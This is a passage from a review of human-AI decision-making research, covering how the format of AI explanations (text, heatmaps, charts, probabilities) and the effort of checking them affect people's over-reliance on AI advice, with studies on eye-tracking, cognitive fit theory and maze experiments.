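| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% | 14 |
| Text, no AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 |
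| Text, AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 |
| Bar chart, AI experience | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6.0 |

People without AI experience followed the written explanations almost regardless of whether the advice was right. Experienced people who read the text did better, but they distinguished good advice from bad no better than the average participant. Experienced people with bar charts followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. Spillner and colleagues only described these subgroup figures and did not test them statistically, so the exact differences are weak evidence. Still, nothing in them suggests that people used the extra time they spent on charts and text to find the AI's mistakes.

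### Where people look

Eye-tracking can show whether people look at an explanation, which response times can't. *When recommendations are explainable* (2026) used it with 277 people and a recommender system, software that suggests things like products or films. The explanation covered the whole model, a single recommendation or both, and each version came as text alone or with illustrations. A control group received no explanation.

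People who received the combined explanation understood the system better than the control group, trusted it more and had a better attitude towards it. Attention statistically accounted for part of the gain in understanding, as people looked longer at the combined explanation and those who looked longer understood more. The researchers assigned the explanations but could not control how long people looked at them, so people who were more interested in the system may have both looked longer and understood more.

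Illustrations could reduce the benefits of the combined explanation, especially its effect on how favourably people judged the system. The pictures may have competed with the text for attention when people already had a lot to take in. Because every explanation contained text, the experiment cannot show the effect of replacing text with pictures. It measured attention, understanding and attitudes, but not reliance.

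In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded both attention and decisions. Nineteen intensive care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while each treated six simulated patients with sepsis in a hospital's simulation suite. They examined a mannequin and its data, then prescribed doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen beside the bed then showed the AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and the physicians confirmed or changed their prescriptions. For two of the six patients, the AI's doses were dangerously high or low.

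The four explanations appeared together, one in each corner of the screen:

- a sentence about how much better the AI rated its doses than the alternatives
- the change in short-term mortality that the AI predicted
- a mainly graphical ranking of the five most important items of patient data
- the three past cases that had most influenced the AI, mostly as text

Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes hold still on one place) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra looking went to the recommendation itself. The average explanation received 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians evidently noticed something odd about the doses, but there is no clear sign that they turned to the explanations to find out what it was.

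This is weaker evidence against explanations than it appears. With 19 physicians, the experiment could have missed a real difference. The explanations for a given patient were also identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so even a physician who studied them carefully would have found no new clue to the error.

Gaze is hard to interpret, as the results for the separate explanations show. Nagendran and colleagues compared the time physicians spent looking at each explanation with the time expected from its size on the screen. Physicians looked at the graphical ranking for 3.3 times as long as expected, and at the text-heavy past cases for 6.1 times as long. Yet they rated the past cases the least useful of the four explanations, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. They may have looked at the past cases for longer only because text takes longer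 to read than a chart. The number of fixations did not correlate with how useful physicians found the explanation for any of the four.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of format because all four explanations appeared at once and each had different content. Both eye-tracking studies measured how much people looked at the explanations, but the two predictions are about how people examine the case afterward. To test them, researchers would have to record how widely people's eyes move over an X-ray or a patient's data after they see a picture and after they read a sentence.

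### How much weight people give to each piece of information

Two people can look at the same word or number for equally long and still disagree about how much it matters. The clearest evidence that an explanation's format affects these judgements comes from research on heatmaps over text.

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from reviews, with every word coloured. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings. The colours were random, so they had no connection with a word's length, position or meaning. If longer words still received higher ratings than shorter ones with the same colour, the workers must have misjudged their importance.

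Short words received lower ratings than their colour justified, probably because they have a smaller coloured area. At the same shade, "unsatisfactory" has almost five times as much colour behind it as "bad". Word length also affected ratings in a second experiment, which used German sentences and a fact-checking task, and in a third, which replaced the random colours with colours based on scores from a real attribution method.

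Some of the errors were not visual. Readers gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words, probably because they would have used those words themselves to judge whether a review was favourable. So they were partly rating how much each word *should* have mattered, rather than what the heatmap showed. They also rated words higher in short sentences, and their ratings drifted as they worked through the 150 examples.

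Schuff and colleagues then showed the scores as bar charts, and the effect of word length disappeared. This makes sense, because a bar's length depends only on the score. Adjusting the heatmap's colours to offset the expected errors also helped, particularly with the drift over time. Neither remedy can stop readers from assuming that the model thinks as they do.

This experiment is evidence that format matters, because the same scores led people to different beliefs about the model. The result resembles Han and Humphreys's finding on conspicuous elements, since a large patch of colour attracts more attention than it should. But the experiment compared two visual formats and didn't include a written one. It also measured how important people thought a word was to the model, but didn't measure how much they relied on the word or the model when making their own decisions.

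In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied the decisions of laypeople playing an investment game and real estate professionals estimating the listing prices of real German apartments. Some participants decided alone, some saw an AI's predictions, and some saw the predictions with feature-attribution explanations. Researchers can work out from such decisions how much weight people give each piece of information. For example, if someone values an apartment with a balcony €10,000 above an otherwise identical one without, and later makes that difference €20,000 for a similar pair, the balcony's weight in their judgement has doubled.

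The explanations changed how much weight participants gave to the information in front of them and their more lasting beliefs about what mattered. They more readily accepted explanations that confirmed what they already thought, so mistaken beliefs could persist or even grow stronger. The new beliefs also affected decisions in related areas.

Participants in Bauer and colleagues' study carried over a belief, for example that one feature predicts price better than another. Lawson tested instead whether people carry over a way of looking, and found no evidence that they do. A doctor who sees ten heatmaps that all highlight the lower lungs might similarly come to expect trouble there, but ten written explanations that name the lower lungs could well have the same effect. Bauer and colleagues compared explanations with no explanations, so their results can't show whether the format makes a difference.

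When people explain why an image belongs to a category, eye-tracking also shows a link between where they look and how they explain. People who use a focused strategy look mostly at the main object and tend to explain with concepts, such as what kind of thing it is. People who use an explorative strategy look around more of the image and tend to describe what they can see.

The difference suggests that how widely someone looks is related to what they say. People can put both concepts and visible details into words, so it doesn't show a difference between text and pictures. It also concerns people who give explanations rather than people who read them. Someone who reads "it has pointed ears and a long tail" might search the image for those parts, while someone who reads "it is a cat" might just check the general impression, but this would need its own experiment. If so, the wording of a textual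 explanation would matter more for attention than the fact that it is text.

### Advice about the whole and advice about the parts

In some experiments, "global" and "local" instead refer to the level of the problem that the AI advises on. For someone furnishing a home, a global AI might suggest which area to use as the living room, and a local AI might suggest where in that room to put the couch.

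One experiment turned this idea into a puzzle with a row of coloured squares, which participants clicked to change their colours. Each pair of squares sat inside a rectangle, and the rectangle's colour depended on whether the two squares matched. Participants played three rounds alone, then six with an AI. The global AI recommended colours for all four rectangles and left participants to choose square colours that would produce them. The local AI recommended exact colours for two of the pairs and their rectangles, and gave no advice about the rest.

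With global advice, people have to fill in the details, and with local advice, they have to complete the pattern. This difference could well affect what they attend to, but the cause would be the content of the advice, not its format. The global AI could show a picture of four coloured rectangles or write "make the first rectangle blue", and its advice would concern the whole pattern either way. An experiment that varies the level of advice therefore doesn't test the effect of format.

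Schwanz, Lui and colleagues (2025) came closer to Navon's method in *The Impact of Cultural Values on Human-AI Collaboration in a Decision-Making Task*, with a task adapted from his figures. They showed 103 people a group of small squares and diamonds and asked which shape was more common. In some trials, a large square or diamond surrounded the group. Participants had to ignore this shape, which either matched the correct answer or conflicted with it. In two of the three blocks of trials, a blue circle on a scale also showed an AI's confidence in each answer. One version of the AI was right 80% of the time and the other 60%.

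The experiment measured eye movements, speed and accuracy. People took 1.54 seconds on average whether the large shape matched the answer or conflicted with it, so the experiment showed no sign of the global interference that Navon found. They were slightly slower, at 1.56 seconds, without a large shape. Schwanz and colleagues suggest that the outline made the task easier by marking where to look.

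The AI barely changed how people looked at the shapes. They made about as many fixations with either AI as without one. Fixations were roughly 15 milliseconds shorter with the more accurate AI, whether or not a large shape was present. Participants were 93% accurate with either AI and without one. Since they did so well alone, they had little reason to consult an AI that was right only 80% or 60% of the time.

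The AI also gave no explanation. A blue circle on a scale showed which answer the AI favoured and how strongly, but didn't point to any of the shapes or describe the group as a whole. A heatmap or a sentence could do either, and might have more effect on where people look. The same task could test this if some trials highlighted a cluster of diamonds alongside the AI's advice and others described that cluster in a sentence.

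## How the task decides which format works better

The better format for an explanation may depend on what the reader wants to find out, because the format affects how much work the reader has to do. A line chart of someone's bank balance shows at once that their savings are shrinking, but a reader who wants the balance on a given day has to estimate it from the axis. A table gives the exact balance, but the reader has to work out the trend.

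### Cognitive fit theory

Iris Vessey, an information systems researcher, developed this idea into cognitive fit theory in 1991, when experiments had not yet settled whether graphs or tables were better. According to the theory, graphs suit spatial tasks, which involve relationships and patterns, such as judging whether spending is rising. Tables suit symbolic tasks, which involve exact values, such as finding the amount spent in June.

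"Spatial" here includes questions that aren't about physical space. *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, a study of decision trees and tables for judging whether vehicles are hostile, gives an example: would the tree classify every vehicle that doesn't stop or slow down as hostile? The reader has to trace several branches to answer.

According to cognitive fit theory, people solve a problem by forming a mental representation of it from both the display and the task. When the two match, "there will be no need to transform the mental representation" (Vessey, quoted on TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory* page). When they don't match, people have to translate between them. The review *Decision making with visualizations* explains that translating takes up working memory, so the amount of translation should help predict how long people take and how many errors they make.

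Suppose a bank's AI advises a loan officer to refuse an application, and the officer can look at the applicant's account:

| Month | Deposits | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| January | €3,100 | €2,600 |
| February | €3,050 | €2,690 |
| March | €3,120 | €2,850 |
| April | €3,000 | €2,860 |
| May | €3,080 | €3,070 |
| June | €3,040 | €3,150 |

If the AI's reason is that the applicant's spending is catching up with their income, a line chart makes this easy to confirm, because the two lines converge and then cross. With the table, the officer has to do six subtractions and notice that the results (500, 360, 270, 140, 10 and −110) fall every month.

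If the reason is instead that withdrawals exceeded deposits by more than €100 in June, an officer can check it in the table with one subtraction. On a chart with gridlines every €500, a gap of €110 looks much like a gap of €90, so the officer either spends time converting the chart into numbers or risks a wrong answer.

The theory is less clear about sentences. Words are symbols, like the numbers in a table, but a sentence can state a pattern outright: "Withdrawals rose from 84% of deposits in January to 104% in June." The officer doesn't have to work out the trend from the numbers. To confirm it, however, the officer has to go back to the account, which takes extra effort.

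Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, tested the theory with 128 MBA students. According to *Decision making with visualizations*, the students answered questions about a year of deposits and withdrawals, presented as a graph or a table. They did markedly better on symbolic tasks when the format matched the task. In general, they preferred tables to graphs. Vessey and Galletta concluded that giving managers the format they like would do little to improve their performance, and that designers should consider the task first.

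A mismatch between format and task can make people less accurate without slowing them down. Dennis and Carte (1998), in *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making*, compared maps with tables. Maps made people faster and more accurate when the task depended on which areas were next to each other. When it didn't, people were still faster with maps, but less accurate. People may not notice that a format is causing errors if it feels quick to use.

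### Visual puzzles and verbal logic

These early experiments had no AI advice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied AI advice on a visual task and a verbal task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. The visual task used RAVEN matrices, puzzles in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel from eight options. The verbal task used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with four options each.

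The participants were university students in science and engineering fields. Each solved ten difficult problems in a one-step design, with an AI that was right about six of them. On the puzzles, 100 students worked in five groups of 20:

- no AI
- the AI's answer only
- the answer with a written explanation by a language model
- the answer with a heatmap
- the answer with the AI's probability for every option

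Eighty students worked on the logic questions in four groups of 20. One group saw only the AI's answer. The other three also saw a language model's explanation, an explanation written by human experts, or probabilities, respectively.

Cohen and colleagues recorded how often students agreed with the AI when it was right, and how often they recovered when it was wrong, that is, rejected its answer and chose the correct one. Students who rejected a wrong answer but picked another wrong one don't count as recovering, so a recovery rate of 16% doesn't mean that students accepted 84% of the AI's errors.

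| Task and support | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
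| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, students without AI got 24.6% right. All four kinds of AI support raised accuracy to between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no reliable differences among them. Probabilities had the best figures. Students recovered from 30 of 80 AI errors with probabilities and 13 of 80 with written explanations, but the differences in recovery across the four groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). The differences in agreement were further from significance (p = .210). With 20 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The results give some reason to suspect that written explanations made the AI's errors harder to notice on the puzzles, but they don't establish it.

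Cognitive fit theory seems to predict that a heatmap would be the most helpful format for a visual puzzle. But the heatmap didn't reliably beat the text or the AI's answer alone, and a set of numbers had the best results. A defender of the theory could reply that the heatmap didn't fit the task, even though it was visual. It showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI, but students needed to see the rule that connected the panels.

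A smaller experiment with 27 students used the same kind of puzzle but showed the AI's answer first, then a heatmap or a written explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after students saw the answer and stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer, at 3.61 out of 5, but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, students were right about a third of the time both before and after the explanation.

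On the logic questions, students who read the language model's explanations were clearly the most accurate. They got 72.5% right and were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. They also had the highest recovery rate, although they left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. The evidence on recovery is weaker than it appears, because the paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy. This is probably a copying error, since the differences in recovery between groups were no larger than those on the puzzles.

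Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations may have worked better on the logic questions because the questions were also verbal, while on the puzzles students had to turn words back into shapes. This is essentially cognitive fit, but they proposed it after seeing the results, as one possibility among several. It also doesn't explain why students who read the expert explanations were 17 percentage points less accurate than those who read the language model's, since both were text about a verbal task.

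The instructions to the language models may explain part of the contrast. The researchers asked for the logic behind the best choice for the puzzles, but for a sentence or two about every choice for the logic questions. A student who reads about all four options can compare them and perhaps notice that the AI has picked the wrong one. Explaining every choice might help with a visual puzzle too.

The quality of the probabilities also differed between the two tasks. On the puzzles, the AI often spread them across several options, which showed students that its answer was uncertain. On the logic questions, the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. The two tasks used different AIs, and even within the puzzle experiment, one model wrote the explanations while another produced the heatmaps and probabilities. The researchers also chose the ten puzzles separately for each kind of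 support.

Finally, no group saw a picture with the logic questions, so this experiment could test only half of the theory's prediction that pictures work better on one task and words on the other.

### Understanding how the AI works

Other experiments have tested which format helps people understand an AI, since that understanding may matter for judging its advice. In one, 280 people recruited online used an AI's help to estimate either a defendant's risk of reoffending or a person's risk of obesity. Apart from a control group, participants received a feature attribution, a rule stating the conditions behind the output, or a counterfactual describing what would have to be different for the output to change. Each kind of explanation came as a graphic or as text, with 20 people per version.

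Participants then picked from a full list the factors they thought the AI had used. The kind of explanation strongly affected precision, the share of their picks that appeared in the explanation. On the obesity task, median precision was about 0.9 with rules, above 0.5 with feature attributions and about 0.3 with counterfactuals, which was no better than with no explanation. Precision did not clearly differ between graphic and text explanations on either task.

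On the obesity task, people who saw graphics became more confident in their own estimates. The researchers suspect this is because graphics look as though more work went into them. Format had no such effect on the reoffending task. On both tasks, format by itself did not affect how often people switched to the AI's answer, although on the obesity task its effect seemed to depend on the kind of explanation.

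Finding the named factors is a symbolic task, so cognitive fit theory would predict better results with text. Recall, the share of the named factors that people picked, partly matched this prediction. On the obesity task, recall was better with text for feature attributions and rules, but with graphics for counterfactuals. On the reoffending task there was no reliable difference. Based on how designers usually present each kind of explanation, the researchers had expected people to prefer graphics for feature attributions and text for rules and counterfactuals. The recall results matched this only for rules. The study had few people per version and made many comparisons, so one pattern on one task is weak evidence for any theory.

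Text had a clearer advantage in the weather and sleep app experiment. In *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine looking after a friend's lemon tree, which cannot survive at 0°C. Participants used a weather app to judge whether to leave the tree outside overnight. One group read a sentence about how many degrees off the forecast might be, another saw a shaded band around the forecast line, and a third got no explanation. The sleep app recommended getting up earlier and explained, in words or in graphs, which data it had used.

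For each app, people chose which of four descriptions best matched how it worked. Those who had read text explanations chose correctly 13 percentage points more often than those who had seen graphics, and 24 points more often than those with no explanation. The advantage of graphics over no explanation was not statistically reliable. People were also more satisfied with the text, although Hein and colleagues had predicted they would be more satisfied with the graphics.

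Hein and colleagues hadn't predicted which format would produce better understanding, but cognitive fit could explain the result after the fact, because the test was verbal. People who had read a sentence about the app could match it to one of the four descriptions, while those who had seen a graph had to put it into words first.

Deciding what to do with the tree is a different task, and the graph might well have been better for it. A band that dips below zero shows the danger directly, whereas readers of the sentence have to subtract the margin of error from the lowest forecast temperature. The experiment didn't record what people would have done with the tree, so the advantage of text may apply more to describing the app than to using it.

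### When the task gets harder

Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, used cognitive fit theory to make predictions before collecting data. They gave 134 industrial managers three tasks about a simulated factory. Some managers used a dashboard of charts and filters, and the others questioned a chatbot with access to the same data. In the easiest task, managers had to find the day with the lowest consumption. In the later tasks, they had to combine more pieces of information.

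Figliè and colleagues predicted that the chatbot would have an advantage that shrank as tasks became harder. A conversation presents information piece by piece, so users have to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them, while a dashboard keeps many values in view. The estimated results were:

| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
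| Easy | 93.3% | 85.7% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Medium | 86.6% | 82.7% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hard | 47.0% | 50.2% | 380 s | 339 s |

The prediction was correct for accuracy, time and mental workload. The chatbot's advantage faded as the tasks got harder, but the dashboard's leads on the harder tasks were small enough to be due to chance. Managers found the chatbot less demanding throughout, although the gap had shrunk by more than half by the hard task.

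The simplest version of cognitive fit theory predicts these results poorly. The chatbot did better for finding the lowest day, even though that task means comparing values, which a chart should make easy. It lost this advantage on the other two tasks, even though Figliè and colleagues class them as mainly symbolic, which should favour words. They explain the pattern with a later version of the theory, in which people facing a complex analytical task may cope better by relying on what they can see. They also suggest that the chatbot was easier to start using. Their successful prediction rested partly on their own earlier exploratory study, so only part of that success is due to the theory.

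Task order could also explain the result. Everyone did the easy task first and the hard one last, so managers in the dashboard group had learned to use the dashboard by the time they reached the difficult tasks. The chatbot also searched the data and composed answers for its users, which is a bigger difference than the one between visual and textual formats.

The experiment measured only intended reliance. Managers were about equally willing to base a decision solely on the chatbot or solely on the dashboard. They were more willing to rely on the chatbot than on the dashboard if they could first verify the information with another tool. A lower workload therefore didn't make them more willing to trust the chatbot's answers without checking them.

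### Stories and causal graphs

The right format may also change within a single task. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows show what affects what. In their main experiment, 240 people answered six questions about two such graphs, one on private tutoring and exam results and one on interest rates. Everyone saw the same graphs, but half also read a direct explanation of the relationships, while the other half read a story that conveyed the same facts through fictional characters and events.

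Story readers answered 91.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 87.9% for readers of the other text. The difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis (odds ratio 1.55, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 7.10), but stories had a small advantage under a different statistical model (1.89, from 1.02 to 3.48). About three-quarters of participants answered every question correctly, so scores could not have been much higher with either text.

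Stories helped mainly with one type of question, where they raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points. These questions asked which factors to hold constant when estimating a total effect. For instance, tutoring affects exam results partly by changing how much students sleep, so comparing only students who sleep equally long would miss that part of the effect. A story that follows events in order may make this easier to grasp. The study had only two questions of each type, and this part of the analysis was exploratory.

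Because everyone in the experiment saw a graph, it doesn't show whether pictures or text work better. The results do suggest that two texts with the same facts can suit different questions. Cognitive fit theory's division of tasks into spatial and symbolic doesn't capture this distinction.

Deng and colleagues then let 24 other people switch freely among a graph, a direct explanation and a story. All 24 used the graph or its interactive features to see how things were connected. Twenty used the direct explanation to check details, such as whether an arrow meant an increase or a decrease. Stories were most useful when the subject was unfamiliar, for example when one participant didn't understand why a larger leaf area makes rice plants more likely to fall over. Seven people found that the stories added irrelevant detail.

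This behaviour is consistent with cognitive fit, as people choose a format to suit the question they have at that moment. But the evidence comes from interviews and observation, and Deng and colleagues offer their account as proposals for later experiments to test. People's choice of a format also doesn't prove that it led to better answers.

### Classifying the task in advance

Researchers can easily use cognitive fit to explain a result after the fact, because most tasks involve both patterns and exact values. The chatbot worked better on the easy factory task, which a researcher could call symbolic because the answer was a single date, but could have called spatial if charts had worked better, because it involved comparing days. The theory makes a real prediction only if researchers classify the task before they see the results.

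According to earlier work, explainable AI research often lacks this kind of theoretical grounding. In *Theorizing Explanations*, Herz and Klesel (2026) set out to address this problem by reviewing 44 experiments from information systems research. They found that psychological and cognitive theories were the most common, and that cognitive fit was among the theories used.

The format that seems to suit a task doesn't always work better. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022) predicted that graphs would help people understand an AI's confidence better than tables would. Participants had to judge for which of several cases the AI would be more confident. Judging how confidence changes from case to case looks like a spatial task, so cognitive fit theory would also have favoured graphs. The later report, *Explaining Model Confidence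 Using Counterfactuals* (2023), found that explanations improved understanding compared with none, but rejected the hypothesis that graphs were better. Some participants had assumed that confidence rose or fell in a straight line when it didn't, and others had read a trend backwards.

Choosing a format is harder when the concern is reliance, because making a decision and checking the AI's advice can call for different formats. A loan officer may decide mainly on the trend in an applicant's finances, which a chart shows best. But if the AI has wrongly reported that June's withdrawals exceeded deposits by €200, the officer needs the exact figures to catch the mistake and could miss it on a chart.

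## How the effort of checking an explanation affects over-reliance

People may over-rely on an AI even when its explanation contains everything they need to catch a mistake, because they may not check it. A loan officer who has the exact June figures on the screen still has to compare them with the AI's claim, and may have forty more applications waiting. Spillner and colleagues found that people often spend less than five seconds on an explanation. Whether they look more closely probably depends on how much effort it takes and how much they gain by being right.

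### When checking is worth it

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is partly a choice, whereas researchers have often attributed it to mental biases or misplaced trust. A person can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, or engage with the task by solving it alone or checking the AI. People weigh these options, though not always consciously, and over-rely when engaging seems to take more effort than it is worth.

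Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this trade-off in words, but it is easy to write as a condition. A person checks the AI's answer if

(accuracy with checking − accuracy of the AI) × reward > cost of checking

The difference in brackets is how much more often users are right when they check than when they accept every answer. The reward is everything that depends on being right, including any penalty for being wrong. The effort of checking is the time and thought users need to test the advice against its explanation. They spend this effort every time they check, even when the AI turns out to be right.

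Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a similar condition for someone choosing between accepting the AI's answer and solving the task alone. The person accepts if

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Whether a rational person accepts an AI's answer depends on the AI's and the person's chances of being right, the effort of solving the task, the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. Because solving the task takes effort, such a person will sometimes accept the answer of an AI they know to be less accurate than themselves. For example, suppose someone would be right 88% of the time alone, has 50 cents at stake and values avoiding the effort at 5 cents. They do slightly better by accepting the answers of an AI that is right 80% of the time.

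The format of an explanation affects over-reliance mainly by changing how much effort it takes to check. Suppose an AI names the exit of a maze and gives the path to it, and is right 80% of the time. A person earns 50 cents for each right answer, would be right 95% of the time after checking, and values a minute of effort at 20 cents. Checking earns them an average of (0.95 − 0.80) × 50 = 7.5 cents more per maze than accepting the AI's answer.

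| Explanation | Time to check | Cost | Gain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path highlighted on the maze | 15 seconds | 5 cents | 7.5 cents | Check |
| Same path as written directions | 90 seconds | 30 cents | 7.5 cents | Accept |

The same person would catch most of the AI's errors with the highlighted path and none with the written directions. Checking the written directions would be worth the effort only if the reward exceeded $2. At a reward of one cent, checking wouldn't be worth it with either format.

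People rarely know an AI's true accuracy, so they decide whether to check its answers based on how accurate they believe it is. Someone who thinks the AI is right 95% of the time sees no gain from checking, however easy the explanation makes it.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 online participants. The experiments date from 2022 or earlier, but the AI was simulated, so better models haven't made the results obsolete. Participants had to choose which of a maze's four possible exits was connected to the start. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The AI suggested the correct exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall.

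Participants first practised with feedback, both alone and with the AI, and then did the test mazes without feedback. They received $4 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus for right answers in the last two experiments only.

The first experiment compared showing the AI's answer alone with showing the answer plus a highlighted path. Half of the 340 participants did 30 easy and medium mazes, six of them with wrong advice, and the other half did 15 hard mazes. Highlighting clearly reduced over-reliance in the hard mazes but not in the easy or medium ones, though the result for medium mazes doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. This pattern fits the cost-benefit account, because people can solve a small maze with little effort, while a highlighted path saves them a long search through a large one.

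In the second experiment, another 170 people received the path in words ("left, left, up, right, down" and so on) beside the maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared them with the 170 people who had seen highlighted paths in the first experiment. Over-reliance was lower with highlighting. The estimated difference was −1.63 in both the medium mazes (95% credible interval −2.78 to −0.56) and the hard ones (−2.57 to −0.69).

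The paper doesn't name the scale of these estimates, but they are almost certainly log-odds, the usual scale for a yes-or-no outcome such as accepting wrong advice. They can't be percentage points, because one interval elsewhere in the paper reaches 154. On the log-odds scale, −1.63 means that the odds of accepting wrong advice were about a fifth as high with a highlighted path as with a written one (e^−1.63 ≈ 0.20). Someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions with written paths would accept about 16% with highlighted ones, and someone who accepted 80% would accept about 44%.

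A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, if the statistical model is right. Both intervals exclude zero, so highlighting very probably did better than writing, but the intervals are wide. In the hard mazes, the odds with highlighting could have been anywhere from 8% to 50% of the odds with writing.

This study tests format more cleanly than most because both groups received the same path. But the researchers recruited the groups at different times rather than assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also analysed whether people accepted wrong advice, not how long they spent tracing the path, so it is an inference that ease of checking explains the result. And a list of directions is an unusually awkward way to describe a route, much as cognitive fit theory would predict. The result shows that a hard-to-check format can stop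 a good explanation from helping people, but it doesn't show that pictures are generally better than text.

Making the errors even more obvious reduced over-reliance further. In an exploratory third experiment, the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted any wrong advice. But an AI that could mark its own mistakes could correct them instead, so designers can't expect this result from an ordinary system.

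In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes, earning one cent per right answer for half of the session and 50 cents for the other half. Their odds of accepting wrong advice were about 2.5 times as high when the reward was one cent. As in the first experiment, highlighting reduced over-reliance.

The fifth study measured how much people valued an explanation. Each of 76 participants repeatedly chose between doing a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits. The offer for the second option fell when they took it and rose when they refused, until they found the two options about equally attractive. In medium mazes, people were willing to give up 18.6 more credits (just under two cents) for a highlighted path than for a written one. They may have wanted the highlighting because it made checking easier, or because it helped them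 finish sooner.

Before using mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried a similar idea with questions about Wikipedia articles, highlighting the answer in a passage of either one paragraph or five. They saw no large effect and stopped early. Many participants said they skimmed the text for key words, so five paragraphs may have been little harder to search than one. The maze results therefore come from a task that the researchers chose partly because it allowed bigger differences in effort.

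### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues tested the effect of rewards in a later experiment with no explanations. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's label and its confidence, then either accepted the label or chose one themselves from 16 options. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. Another earned 3 pence for each, plus a 3-pence bonus if they had chosen the answer themselves. A third earned 3 pence for each, plus a 6-pence bonus if they had chosen the answer themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

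| Payment | Accepted the AI's label | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The bonuses changed behaviour greatly, as the cost-benefit account predicts, but changed accuracy only slightly. Much of the apparent independence was not real, because with a bonus on every image, people who declined the AI's label often entered the same label themselves to collect the money. Both bonuses also made people less likely to accept the AI's label on images where the AI usually did better than people, so a higher reward for independent work can replace over-reliance with under-reliance. The bonus for images where the AI was unsure helped more because it directed effort to the images where the AI was most likely to be wrong.

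Accepting some wrong advice can be sensible for the user. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Accepting the AI's advice is the right policy for this person, but an experimenter who counts accepted errors will record over-reliance whenever the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld suggest judging reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. In a hospital, however, the doctor does the work of checking while the patient suffers most of the harm from an error, so a choice that suits the doctor may be bad for the patient.

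### The explanation has to make the answer checkable

A quick-to-read explanation is useful only if it helps the person tell whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld call this verifiability and argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they provide it. A path drawn through a maze makes the answer easy to verify, because following a route can be much quicker than finding one. Fok and Weld compare this with mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as colouring a network with three colours so that no neighbouring points match.

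If the path an AI highlights in a maze crosses no walls, it proves that the AI's chosen exit is reachable. If the path crosses a wall, the exit may still be reachable, because another route might lead to it. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes, however, a path through a wall always meant that the exit was wrong, which participants could learn during practice. Few real explanations give such a definite sign of an error.

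Two explanations in the same format can differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, an AI can highlight "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, and the reader has all the evidence they need. If the AI judges a film review to be positive, it might highlight praise for the special effects. The reader can confirm that the praise is there, but the review may go on to call the film terrible. To find out, the reader has to read the whole review, which was the original task.

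What the explanation covers also matters. Suppose the task is to find which of three exits has the shortest route. A path drawn only to the exit the AI recommends doesn't show that the other two are farther away, so Fok and Weld expect it to help little. Paths to all three exits should help much more.

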